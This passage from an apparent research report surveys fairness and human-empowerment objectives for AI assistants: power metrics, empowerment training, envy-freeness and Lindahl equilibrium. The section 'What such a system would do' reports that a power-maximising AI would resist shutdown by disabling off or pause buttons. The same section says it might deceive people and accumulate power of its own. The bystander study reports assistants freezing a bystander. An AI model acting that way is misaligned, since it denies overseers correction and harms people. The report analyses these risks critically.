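where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If time has run out, it is 0. So $C$ is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a goal that the person is certain to attain in ten steps has a $C$ of about 0.90. Since the calculation uses a realistic model of behaviour, a person's likely mistakes reduce $C$ as well.

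The person's individual power is then

$$I_h = \log_2 N_h, \qquad N_h = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} \big(C_h^g\big)^{\zeta}.$$

$N_h$ is the effective number of attainable goals. Someone who can choose among four goals and be certain of attaining the chosen one has $N_h = 4$ and a power of 2 bits. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1 so that goals a person can attain reliably count for more. With $\zeta = 2$, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, four goals that each have a 50 per cent chance of being attained together count as one goal.

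Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, except for the precise form of $C$, which they chose for simplicity. The formula uses a logarithm because one axiom requires a person's power in different areas to add up when those areas don't affect each other. For example, if a person can attain any of four goals in housing and, independently, any of eight in health, they can attain any of 32 combined goals. The logarithm gives 2 bits for housing and 3 bits for health, which add up to the 5 bits for the combined goals.

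Suppose there are five possible goals for the two users: understanding a lease, appealing a fine, writing to a school, following a medicine leaflet, and leaving things as they are. The fussy user can attain all five, so he has $N = 5$. The Tigrinya speaker can certainly leave things as they are, but has a one-in-four chance of attaining each of the others. Ignoring delay, she has $N = 1 + 4 \times 1/16 = 1.25$.

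The calculation uses neither her rating of the answers nor his standards. "Reading an answer in beautiful prose" could be a sixth goal, but it would count once for everybody, whether or not they cared about it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, adds that a probability can't exceed 1. This rules out "utility monsters", people whose satisfaction has no upper limit and who would therefore get all the resources if the sum of satisfaction were maximized. Because the range is fixed from 0 to 1, the developer also doesn't have to choose a zero point.

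### From one person's goals to everybody's

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual powers into an aggregate,

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

This is the power mean from the start of the report in a different form. Since $I_h = \log_2 N_h$, each term of the sum is $N_h^{-\xi}$. For $n$ people,

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h N_h^{-\xi} = \xi \log_2 M_{-\xi}(N_1,\dots,N_n) - \log_2 n.$$

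If the group stays the same, the option with the highest $P$ is therefore the one with the highest power mean of the effective numbers of goals, with exponent $p = -\xi$. At $\xi = 1$ this is the harmonic mean, and as $\xi$ grows the choice of option approaches max-min.

If $\xi = 1$ and two people can each attain four goals for certain, the sum is $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$, so $P = 1$. If one can instead attain 16 goals and the other 2, the sum is $1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16$ and $P$ is about 0.83. The equal division scores higher, although the unequal one has a higher average (9 instead of 4) and a higher geometric mean (5.7 instead of 4).

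For the fussy user and the Tigrinya speaker, the sum is $1/5 + 1/1.25 = 1$, so $P = 0$. Raising the Tigrinya speaker's chances from one in four to one in two would increase her $N$ to 2 and $P$ to about 0.51. Giving the fussy user four more goals that he can attain with certainty would increase $P$ to only about 0.13.

The exponent has to be negative because Heitzig and Potham require that moving a bit from somebody with five to somebody with one be an improvement. Nash welfare, at $p = 0$, ranks options by the total number of bits, so such a transfer makes no difference. The same formula follows from an alternative axiom, which says that some losses must be so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

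They work out how far this protection extends in a corollary. Suppose $k+1$ people have 1 bit each, meaning that each can choose between two certain goals. If one of them drops to 0 bits and so loses the choice, no gain to the other $k$, however large, can make up for it as long as

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

The proof compares the sum inside $P$ before and after the change, since $P$ falls as this sum rises. Before the change, each of the $k+1$ people contributes $2^{-\xi}$, and the total, $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$, is at most 1. Afterwards, the person without a choice contributes 1 and the others add a positive amount, so the sum is larger and $P$ is lower.

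At $\xi = 1$, the earlier version's example value, this protects a person against only one other. If two others benefit, the loss is acceptable once each of them can attain more than four goals. If a million others benefit, each needs to gain only about two millionths of a goal. Protecting one user against a million others takes a $\xi$ of about 20, which is close to max-min. Heitzig and Potham admit that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. For a chatbot with many users, though, a small $\xi$ is more dangerous, because it would let the developer take away a few people's last options in exchange for tiny conveniences for everyone else.

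Heitzig and Potham's full objective also combines $P$ over time and over uncertain futures, using similar formulas that favour steady and predictable power. The system then chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that score better. The choice is random because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which full optimisation might sacrifice.

### What such a system would do

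Heitzig and Potham work out some of the resulting behaviour in small mathematical models and conjecture the rest. We would want much of this behaviour from an assistant. If people's power grows in proportion to their resources, or more slowly, the system divides the resources equally. It tends to follow social norms because people plan on the assumption that others will follow them. It also makes binding commitments about how it will respond, because people can achieve more when they know what to expect.

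The system also asks for confirmation, but only a limited number of times. In one model, a person wants the system to do either A or B but picks the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, $C$ is 0.89 if the system obeys at once and 0.96 if it first asks the person to confirm. Asking a second time lowers $C$ slightly because of the delay, so the system asks once.

The system also limits the number of options it offers. Suppose a person who faces $k$ options picks the one they want with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+k-1)$, where $\beta$ is how consistently they choose. The best number of options is then about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or 19 for $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overload, but with 19 options the person gets what they want only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a menu of five. The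 longer menu still scores higher, because 19 goals at 53 per cent count as 5.3 goals and five at 83 per cent count as only 3.5. Most people would probably rather have the menu of five, and a higher $\zeta$ would make the best menu shorter.

Another model makes more worrying predictions. In it, a person can pause the system with one button and destroy it with another, and the system can disable either. In most cases it disables only the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. If people depend on it heavily or would pause it often, it disables both. In one numerical example, where a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without, the system stops allowing pauses once the chance of a pause exceeds about 1 in 11 per step.

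It might also deceive people about each other. Suppose everybody would cooperate only if they expected others to, and most people in fact wouldn't. Falsely believing that others will cooperate could then leave everybody able to achieve more. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system's own model predicts. The system could also gain power for itself, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. To keep people from becoming too dependent on the system, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as if it might break down at any time.

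Heitzig and Potham argue that it isn't clear whether all these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as measured. This is a weak defence of disabling an off switch. The measurement comes from the system's own model of the world, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models. If the model wrongly implied that people needed the system, the system would disable the switch just as it would if the model were right, and people would lose the means to correct it.

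### Training an assistant to empower its user

Heitzig and Potham's paper contains proofs and small numerical examples, but no trained system. The experiments so far use an older measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world, or how much knowing the action helps to predict what happens. If four buttons open the same door, knowing which one the person pressed doesn't help, so the empowerment is zero. If each button opens a different door and the person presses them equally often, the empowerment is 2 bits.

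It isn't obvious that people with more influence over the future get more of what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a connection. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the empowerment a person has when acting as they normally do, added up over time with later steps discounted. Let $J$ be the reward they collect, averaged over all the rewards they might be pursuing. Then

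$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\beta$ is again the person's consistency and $e$ is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a reasonable average reward. The proof assumes a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and possible rewards spread evenly over all the states. The guarantee is also only an average, so it promises nothing to a person with one particular goal.

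Myers and colleagues tested an assistant with simulated people in the cooking game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points when the assistant maximised the person's empowerment, 69 when it moved at random, and 39 when it tried to infer what the person wanted.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. These models often guess what a programmer is trying to do and produce a long block of code that then needs fixing. The paper's method trains the model to write only what is obvious and to stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

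It needs no ratings. The researchers take an existing program, cut it off at a random point, and let a language model estimate how predictable the continuation is. They then train the assistant to produce the longest continuation $\ell$ for which

$$-\log \hat\pi(\ell \mid \text{the program so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. Predictable text carries little information about where the program is going, so writing it gives the programmer hardly any influence. If the assistant writes it, the programmer's next keystroke is more likely to be one that matters.

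Ellis and colleagues trained their empowering assistant on 4,138 competition problems, with one attempted solution each. In simulations, a second language model played the programmer and could accept or reject each suggestion. This simulated programmer solved hard problems almost three times as often, on average, with the empowering assistant as with one trained to continue the same programs without looking for decision points.

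Eighteen people then tried the empowering assistant and a baseline without knowing which was which. The baseline was the same small model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Seventy-eight per cent said they would prefer to use the empowering assistant. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the baseline's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. As a result, participants accepted slightly fewer suggestions from it in total, roughly 17 each instead of 21, even though most preferred it.

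The study measured what people enjoyed and accepted. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether the participants solved more of their problems, so the evidence that the method increases what people can do comes from the simulated programmer. The evidence from real people is about satisfaction, which is a little awkward because the method is meant to replace satisfaction as the target.

### The person the assistant isn't helping

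All these assistants had one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. On a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The assistant can move boxes that block the way. Its training target depends only on the user, and the researchers measure afterwards how the bystander's empowerment has changed.

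The experiment compared two training targets and four levels of ability, with 100 randomly generated layouts for each level. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less control than with an assistant that moved at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to advance the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
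| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the targets is large for the stronger assistants but could be chance for the two weaker ones. An assistant that works towards the user's goal repeatedly freezes the bystander, apparently because the bystander might get in the way. One that maximises the user's empowerment has less reason to do this, because it already assumes that the bystander will wander about when it calculates empowerment.

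In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them harmed the bystander just by ending up on the bystander's goal. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved it because freeing the bystander didn't help the user.

That last case shows a weakness in using a random assistant as the baseline. A random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. The generator also places the user where boxes can trap them, which makes moving boxes unusually important. The percentages therefore don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders. The comparison between targets is more reliable, since both used the same layouts and baseline.

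The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the target. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts by maximising the sum of the two people's empowerment. An assistant that empowered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint target, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, and the user collected less.

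Empowerment is measured in bits, so adding two people's empowerment is roughly like using Nash welfare on the number of outcomes each can bring about. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would give more weight to whichever of the two had less control. Nobody has tested whether it would rescue more bystanders or leave the user worse off. It requires the developer to know who the bystanders are and what they can do, which is much harder outside a gridworld. For a shared chatbot policy, the bystanders include everyone the training data leaves out, such as tenants whose landlords use the chatbot to write eviction notices.

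### Who decides what counts

Overruling people's opinions of how well they are doing can be criticized as paternalistic. London and Heidari consider when it is acceptable to override somebody's choice for their own good. In their example, a man distracted while talking with a friend on a subway platform steps onto a train going the wrong way, and the friend pulls him off. They think this is justified because the friend knows where the man wants to go, the man is missing a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the hand is a minor intrusion. An adult child who secretly installs a monitoring device in a parent's home meets hardly any of these conditions, especially if the parent values privacy more than safety.

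The contented Tigrinya speaker doesn't meet them either, because there is plenty of time to show her what a good answer looks like. But giving her usable answers doesn't override her choices, since she can ignore them, just as people who can afford food can fast. In this respect a target based on capabilities is less paternalistic than one based on functionings, which would reward the developer only if she read her lease.

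The charge of paternalism is harder to answer when the developer has a limited budget. If it pays for legal labels in Tigrinya because control over one's environment is on the list of capabilities, and a Tigrinya speaker would rather have had help with recipes, the developer has overruled her. In Dworkin's auction she could have spent her tokens on recipes. A believer in capabilities could reply that people who have never had usable legal advice don't know what it is worth to them. That may be true of her, but paternalists usually make the same argument.

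Gabriel responds to disagreement about values by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to establish which beliefs are true. Stakeholders could draw up the list themselves on these terms. They would need a procedure for settling disagreements about it, and any such procedure divides influence among them in some way. A short list of things that nearly everyone needs would at least give them less to disagree about.

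Counting every possible goal avoids having to judge which ones are worthwhile, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one goal. If the set contains sixteen goals about formatting a document and one about keeping a home, a person who can attain only the formatting goals has 4 bits of power, while a person who can attain only the housing goal has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the measure by accident or be used to manipulate it. They suggest treating each possible state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the system's model divides the world into states.

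Weighting every goal equally is also a value judgement, and counting options can't account for the fact that people are sometimes glad to give some up. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple can travel to fewer places after having a child, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having one.

Heitzig and Potham mention the compromise of weighting each goal by how likely people are to have it. They have in mind a system that gradually learns what its users want, but a developer could instead take one set of weights from a survey of the whole population and use it for everyone. The fussy user's standards would hardly affect the result, because he would be one respondent among thousands. Understanding a lease would get a high weight, since speakers of every language want to do that, but writing a sermon in Tigrinya would get almost none, however much it matters to the few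 people who have to write one.

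## Testing for envy, with separate outputs and with a shared policy

To measure what people are able to do, a developer has to decide which goals count. The developer doesn't have to decide this when testing for envy, because each stakeholder judges, by their own standards, whether they would rather have what someone else received than what they received themselves.

Let $A_i$ be what stakeholder $i$ received, and let $u_i$ be the value that $i$ puts on things. Under the definition that goes back to Foley (1967) and Varian (1974), an allocation is envy-free if

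$$u_i(A_i) \ge u_i(A_j) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Because the same $u_i$ appears on both sides, the test compares one person's view of two bundles. It never compares two people's scores.

In the example with two labelers, suppose labeler 1 gets response $b$ and labeler 2 gets $a$. Labeler 1 values $b$ at 3/4 and $a$ at 1/2, and labeler 2 values $a$ at 1/2 and $b$ at 3/8, so neither envies the other. If labeler 1 halves every score, $b$ gets 3/8 and $a$ gets 1/4. If labeler 1 instead subtracts 1/4 from every score, $b$ gets 1/2 and $a$ gets 1/4. Labeler 1 still prefers $b$ in both cases, so the developer can test for envy without knowing the scale or level of anyone's scores, which it couldn't learn from their choices anyway. The result also holds if labeler 1 is careless, as long as they still pick $b$ more than half the time.

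The test also ignores how well anybody is served. The fussy user envies nobody, because nobody else gets prose that he would like better. Unfortunately, the Tigrinya speaker may not envy anybody either. She can't read the English answers that other people get, and if the developer gave her another user's personalised model, its Tigrinya would be just as garbled. But she envies English speakers if we compare what the developer spent on each group, because she would rather have their budget spent on Tigrinya. The result therefore depends on what the developer counts as each user's share.

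### Why favourites pass the test

When outputs aren't scarce, a developer can pass the test by giving each user their favourite output. Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Envy-Free Classification* that this makes their problem different from dividing a cake, where a slice given to one person can't go to anyone else. The test matters only when a budget or the developer's objective conflicts with what users want.

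They study a system that assigns each person $x$ a probability distribution $h(x)$ over outcomes, such as adverts or credit card offers. The developer wants to minimise some loss, for instance lost revenue, subject to

$$u(x, h(x)) \ge u(x, h(x')) \quad \text{for all people } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Bob may get a card with a higher annual fee than Alice's, as long as he prefers his own card, perhaps because its rewards suit him better.

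Randomising can make envy-freeness much cheaper to achieve. Suppose a developer runs a small, a medium and a large model, which cost 1, 5 and 10 cents per answer, and would like to give Ana the medium model and Ben the small one. Ben values the three models at 0.5, 0.6 and 1, so he envies Ana. Giving him the medium model too would cost 5 cents per answer. The developer could instead give him the small model 80 per cent of the time and the large one 20 per cent of the time. On average, this is worth 0.6 to him, as much as Ana's model, and costs 2.8 cents per answer. We assume that Ana has no use for the large model and doesn't envy Ben. Balcan and colleagues show that the best fixed assignment can cost arbitrarily many times as much as the best random one.

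Zafar and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the idea in 2017, called preferred treatment, which compares groups. As Balcan and colleagues describe it, each group has its own decision rule, and no group may prefer another group's rule. There is one desirable outcome, such as a loan, and a group's utility is the fraction of its members who get it. But a group can be free of envy when its members aren't. If a bank's rule for group A approves 60 of the group's 100 members, and its rule for group B would approve only 55 of those 100, group A has no reason to envy group B. Some of those 55 may still be people whom group A's rule rejects, and they would prefer group B's rule.

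### People whose preferences nobody has checked

A developer can look for envy only within a sample of people whose preferences it knows, and most users aren't in the sample. Suppose $q$ numbers describe each person, and people with similar numbers have similar preferences. The developer can then give each new user what the most similar person in the sample got. This works if the sample is large enough, but the required size grows exponentially with $q$.

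Balcan and colleagues prove that no other way of extending the assignments does better in the worst case. They divide the space of possible people into $4^q$ small cubes, where $q$ is the number of numbers describing each person. They put one person at the centre of each cube and toss a coin to decide which of two outcomes that person prefers. Even if the developer samples half of these people and gives each of them their favourite, it learns nothing about the other half and will guess wrong for about half of those. With ten numbers per person, the sample would contain 524,288 people. In at least one in 25 random pairs drawn from the whole population, the first person would still substantially envy the second.

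The developer can avoid this by considering only fairly simple assignment rules. In one such family, each rule scores outcomes with a weighted sum of features and gives the person the outcome with the highest score. If a random mixture of a few such rules is envy-free in a large enough sample, it is also approximately envy-free in the population. The required sample size grows almost in proportion to the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many people's outcomes the family of rules can vary independently. For weighted-sum rules, this dimension is at most the number of weights. A component that picks one of a dozen writing styles for each user could be this simple, but a personalised language model with billions of weights is much more complex.

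### When envy isn't a complaint

Envy-freeness is far too strict when everybody wants the same thing. If there are only two outcomes and everyone prefers the same one, each person must have exactly the same chance of getting it. Balcan and colleagues concede that this requirement is unreasonable for predicting who will repay a loan. It would be equally unreasonable to apply it to a chatbot that explains lethal drug doses to verified nurses but not to anonymous users who also want to know.

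Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, use the example of a university that assigns its graduates interviews with employers. Three equally qualified candidates each have a different favourite employer. Individual fairness, a criterion Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to get similar chances of each outcome, so it rules out giving each candidate their favourite interview. Envy-freeness allows this. But if a fourth candidate with much lower grades wants the same employer as the first and gets no interview, they envy the first. This violates envy-freeness, although most people wouldn't call it unfair.

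Their solution combines the two criteria. A number $d(i,j)$ between 0 and 1 states how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and $D$ measures how different two lotteries over outcomes are. For every pair, there has to be some lottery $p$ that person $i$ could have been given such that

$$D\big(p, \pi(j)\big) \le d(i,j) \quad\text{and}\quad i \text{ likes } \pi(i) \text{ at least as much as } p,$$

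where $\pi(i)$ is what $i$ actually gets. In other words, $i$ must be treated much like $j$ or better than that by $i$'s own standards.

Suppose a nurse gets a full answer to questions about doses 90 per cent of the time, and the developer sets the difference between her and a medical student at 0.3. If $D$ is the difference in their chances of a full answer, the student must get one at least 60 per cent of the time. Envy-freeness would require 90 per cent. If the developer set the difference at 0.9 or more, the student wouldn't need to get any full answers.

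Any allocation that satisfies either of the older criteria also satisfies this one. However, somebody has to decide how similar users' claims are, and Balcan and colleagues proposed envy-freeness because they doubted that anybody could. A developer who can do this has already resolved most of the difficulty in interpreting low scores.

### Auditing a recommender

Even a developer who intends to give everybody their favourite may fail, because it has only an estimate of what people like. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, describe how to check for this. A system that recommends songs has a separate policy $\pi^m$ for each user $m$. It is $\epsilon$-envy-free if

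$$u^m(\pi^n) \le u^m(\pi^m) + \epsilon \quad \text{for all users } m \text{ and } n.$$

Existing records can't show whether this is true, because they contain users' reactions only to what they were shown. The auditor therefore sometimes shows user $m$ what the system would have recommended to user $n$ in the same situation, and records how $m$ responds. For each policy it tries on $m$, it keeps a range of plausible values for $m$'s average satisfaction. It drops another user's policy once the top of that policy's range is no more than $\epsilon$ above the bottom of the range for $m$'s own. If the range for another user's policy lies entirely above the range for $m$'s own, the auditor reports envy. If it has dropped every other policy, it certifies that $m$ envies nobody by more than $\epsilon$. It returns to $m$'s usual recommendations whenever the experiment risks lowering $m$'s satisfaction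 by more than a set fraction of its normal level.

Checking every pair of users would take too long in a large system. If the auditor is content to show that at least 90 per cent of users envy at most 10 per cent of the others, it needs only 41 users and 75 other people's policies for each, however many users the system has. (This is for 95 per cent confidence.)

The audit still requires many responses from each of the 41. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the theoretical bound for ruling out a policy exactly as good as the user's own is on the order of $1/\epsilon^2 = 400$ recommendations, or 30,000 for 75 such policies, leaving out constants and logarithms. A keen listener might play that many songs in a few years, but nobody asks a chatbot that many legal questions. Borrowing other users' policies can also raise privacy problems, as Do and colleagues warn. A chatbot's auditor would need to keep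 Ana's personalised answers from revealing to Ben what the model remembers about her.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ brings back some of the dependence on scale. Suppose a user values their own recommendations at 0.60 and another user's at 0.68. The difference of 0.08 is too large for the auditor to certify that the first user envies nobody. If the first user halves every rating, the difference falls to 0.04 and the auditor may certify it. Careless rating has a similar effect, because random ratings make all policies look alike.

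Do and colleagues simulated users from Last.fm music histories and MovieLens film ratings, and compared the best possible recommendations with ones that also tried to make everyone equally satisfied. Nobody envied anybody under the best recommendations. On Last.fm, equalising lowered total satisfaction from 1,726 to 1,552, and 61 per cent of users then envied somebody by more than 0.05. On MovieLens, the total fell from 1,761 to 1,671, and 13 per cent of users envied somebody by that much. Equalising can create envy because the system has to recommend things that a well-served user likes less, while other users may still get things that this user likes.

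The researchers also varied how many hidden factors the system used to represent people's tastes. There was little envy when the system had enough factors to capture those tastes, and more when it had fewer. With only one factor there was no envy, because the system recommended the same popular items to everybody.

### When everybody receives the same thing

The one-factor recommender is in effect a shared policy. Any shared policy passes the test for envy, because $A_i$ and $A_j$ are identical. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024) observe in *Harm Ratio* that people can still resent how much weight someone else's wishes received, even though that person has nothing for them to envy. Several other criteria are meant to capture such complaints without comparing people's scores.

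The simplest test is the proportional share, which requires that each of $n$ stakeholders get at least $1/n$ of the satisfaction they would get from their favorite policy. Labeler 1's best response is worth 3/4, so labeler 1's share is 3/8. Labeler 2's share is 1/4. Both responses are worth more than 3/8 to labeler 1 and more than 1/4 to labeler 2, so any policy passes.

The shares are easy to reach because neither labeler could end up with zero. Ebadian and colleagues mention a stronger version that counts only what each person gains over their worst option. Labeler 1 must get at least half of the improvement from $a$ to $b$, which requires $b$ at least half the time, and labeler 2 likewise needs $a$ at least half the time. Only a coin flip between the two responses satisfies both, and this is also the outcome of random dictatorship. The stronger version doesn't change if somebody adds a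 constant to all their scores.

With many stakeholders, a proportional share guarantees very little. Suppose six of ten people want response A and the other four want B, and each values the response they want at 1 and the other at 0. Each person is entitled to an expected value of only 0.1, so a policy that gives A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent passes.

The core extends the idea to groups. A policy $\pi$ is in the core if there are no group $S$ and alternative policy $\pi'$ such that

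$$\frac{|S|}{n}\, u_i(\pi') \ge u_i(\pi) \quad \text{for everyone in } S,$$

with at least one person strictly better off. The six people can point out that 60 per cent of a policy that always gives A is worth 0.6 to each of them, so they can object to any policy that gives A less often than that. By the same argument, the other four can insist on B 40 per cent of the time.

Random dictatorship would also produce this 60–40 policy. But suppose all ten people value a compromise C at 0.8. Random dictatorship never chooses C, because it is nobody's favourite. The 60–40 policy is then outside the core, because all ten people would jointly object to it in favour of C.

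### Personal prices

In Dworkin's auction, everybody faces the same prices and buys different things, but under a shared policy everybody gets the same thing, so the prices have to differ instead. This is the idea behind Lindahl equilibrium, which the economist Erik Lindahl published in 1919.

*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as follows. Each of $n$ stakeholders has a budget of $1/n$ and a personal price for every response. The policy must be the best one that each stakeholder can afford at their own prices. For each response, the stakeholders' prices must add up to at most 1, and to exactly 1 if the policy uses that response.

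In the example without the compromise, each of the six people who want A has a budget of 1/10 and faces a price of 1/6 for A, so each can buy 60 per cent. Their price for B is zero, so they don't mind receiving it the rest of the time. The other four face a price of 1/4 for B, so the same budget buys 40 per cent. The smaller group's price is higher because fewer people share the cost.

A developer doesn't need to search for the prices. Suppose it picks the policy with the highest Nash welfare, the product of everybody's satisfaction. If we raise the probability of response $a$ slightly at the expense of the rest, the logarithm of the product can't increase, which means that

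$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{u_i(a)}{u_i(\pi)} \le 1, \quad \text{with equality if } \pi \text{ uses } a.$$

The terms $u_i(a)/(n\,u_i(\pi))$ are the personal prices, and the calculation is much like the one for equal budgets. When a policy's value to a person is the average value of its responses, the policies with the highest Nash welfare are exactly the Lindahl policies. They are all in the core and give every stakeholder a value above zero.

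As with equal budgets, rescaling one person's scores doesn't change the outcome, but moving the zero point does. With the original scores, the policy with the highest Nash welfare always gives $b$ to the two labelers. If we measure each labeler's satisfaction from their worst option instead, it gives $a$ and $b$ half the time each. Always measuring from the worst option would mean nobody has to guess where zero is, but the outcome could then depend on responses the system would never use. If the developer adds a third response that is worth nothing to either labeler, the worst option is then worth zero to both, and the policy goes back to always giving $b$.

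### How much one person's presence costs another

The core is about groups that claim their share, whereas envy is between two people. Ebadian and colleagues wanted a criterion for shared policies that, like envy, compares one person with another. They start from what happens when one person envies another in an ordinary division of goods.

Suppose $i$ envies $j$, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the things in it. If we give everything $j$ has to $i$, then $i$'s satisfaction more than doubles, because $i$ valued $j$'s bundle more than their own. Nobody except $j$ is worse off. This describes envy using only each person's satisfaction under two outcomes, so it also makes sense when everybody gets the same thing.

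An outcome $o$ has an individual harm ratio of $\alpha$ if there are no two people $i$ and $j$ and no alternative $o'$ such that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u_i(o') > \alpha\, u_i(o) \quad\text{and}\quad u_k(o') \ge u_k(o) \text{ for everyone except } i \text{ and } j.$$

A lower ratio means a fairer outcome. At a ratio of 1, nobody could more than double their satisfaction at the expense of at most one other person.

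We can compute this ratio for the two stakeholders who shared 200 labels. Under max-min, L had 50 legal labels worth 150 to it, and would have had labels worth 400 without M. L's ratio is half of 400 divided by 150, or 4/3. With equal budgets, L had labels worth 300 out of a possible 400, and M had labels worth 100 out of a possible 200. The ratio is 2/3 for L and 1 for M, so the allocation's ratio is 1, the larger of the two.

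For two people, a ratio of 1 is equivalent to envy-freeness. With more people, a ratio of 1 is a much stronger condition than envy-freeness, because $i$ can also propose to rearrange what everyone else has. An envy-free division can have a ratio as high as $n/2$.

Maximising Nash welfare guarantees a ratio of 1, even with a shared policy. Let $\pi$ be the policy with the highest Nash welfare. By the inequality from the last section, the ratios $u_i(\pi')/u_i(\pi)$ average at most 1 for any alternative $\pi'$, so they add up to at most $n$. Now suppose some $\pi'$ more than doubled $i$'s satisfaction and hurt only $j$. Then $i$'s ratio would be above 2, $j$'s at least 0, and the other $n-2$ people's at least 1 each. The ratios would add up to more than $2 + 0 + (n-2) = n$, which is impossible.

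The guarantee has two conditions. The set of possible outcomes must include its own limits, so that a best outcome exists. For any two outcomes, there must also be one that is at least as good for everybody as a random mixture of the two. Both conditions hold if a developer can randomise among a fixed list of responses.

But a harm ratio of 1 guarantees little by itself. Ebadian and colleagues give an example with three people and two outcomes. The first outcome is worth 1, 1 and 0 to them, and the second is worth 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The first outcome gives the third person nothing, but it still has a ratio of 1 because any change that helps this person hurts the other two. With a million users, practically every change to a chatbot hurts more than one person, so hardly any policy would fail the test.

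They therefore define a group version, in which a group $S$ may propose an alternative that hurts another group $T$, but the more people it hurts, the more the members of $S$ must gain. The factor $\tfrac12$ becomes $|S|/|S \cup T|$. In the example, the third person can object to the first outcome as a group of one against a group of two, since a third of 1 is more than zero. If $T$ contains everybody, the group version reduces to the core. The policy with the highest Nash welfare also has a group ratio of 1. Any policy with a group ratio of 1 achieves at least half of the highest possible Nash welfare, if we measure Nash welfare by the geometric mean instead of the product.

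### When the developer has to pick one

A rulebook either allows something or doesn't. If two stakeholders disagree about a rule and care about nothing else, one of them gets zero and the harm ratio is infinite, whatever the developer decides. Ebadian and colleagues tested several methods in situations like this, where outcomes can't be mixed.

One set of experiments allocated indivisible goods, using simulated preferences and real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things fairly. Maximising Nash welfare and maximising the lowest satisfaction (max-min) gave the lowest harm ratios. Maximising the sum of satisfaction did badly and often left somebody with nothing. We can't learn much about expensive tastes from the good result for max-min, though, because everyone's values for the goods added up to the same total, as in the fairness questionnaire.

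They also assigned reviewers to papers from three machine learning conferences, in samples of 50 papers, treating each paper as a stakeholder that wants expert reviewers. Nash welfare and an approximate max-min method again did well, as did letting papers take turns picking a reviewer. A method that guarantees an assignment in the core had by far the worst harm ratios. The core protects groups that could do better by reviewing each other's papers, but this evidently doesn't stop one paper from losing out badly to another.

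When text has a limited length, as with the lists of statements that shared a budget of words, there may be no outcome in the core. Ordinarily, people who want a statement that would take up 10 per cent of the budget have a complaint if they make up more than 10 per cent of the population. Song and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* that if the required group size is multiplied by 6.24, there is always an outcome that leaves no group with a complaint. The best previous factor was 32, and no factor below 2 is possible in general.

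This guarantee is mathematically impressive but provides little protection in practice. The group that wants 10 per cent of the words would have to make up more than 62 per cent of the population. For anything longer than about 16 per cent of the budget, the guarantee never applies, because the group would have to be larger than the whole population.

A lottery over outcomes does better, and with a factor of 2, Song and Nguyen can give each person at least a 63 per cent chance of being protected by the outcome. Their results assume that any two outcomes can be combined into one that everybody likes at least as much as either. This is plausible for a list of opinions, but not for a rulebook, where one group may object to the very rule another group wants.

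### One statement for people who disagree

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, by Blair and Larson (2026), applies the core to text generation. They want a language model to write a statement that reflects several people's opinions. A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, so its possible statements form a tree that branches at each token. For each person, they prompt a language model with that person's opinion, then measure the person's satisfaction with a statement by the probability that the prompted model would write it.

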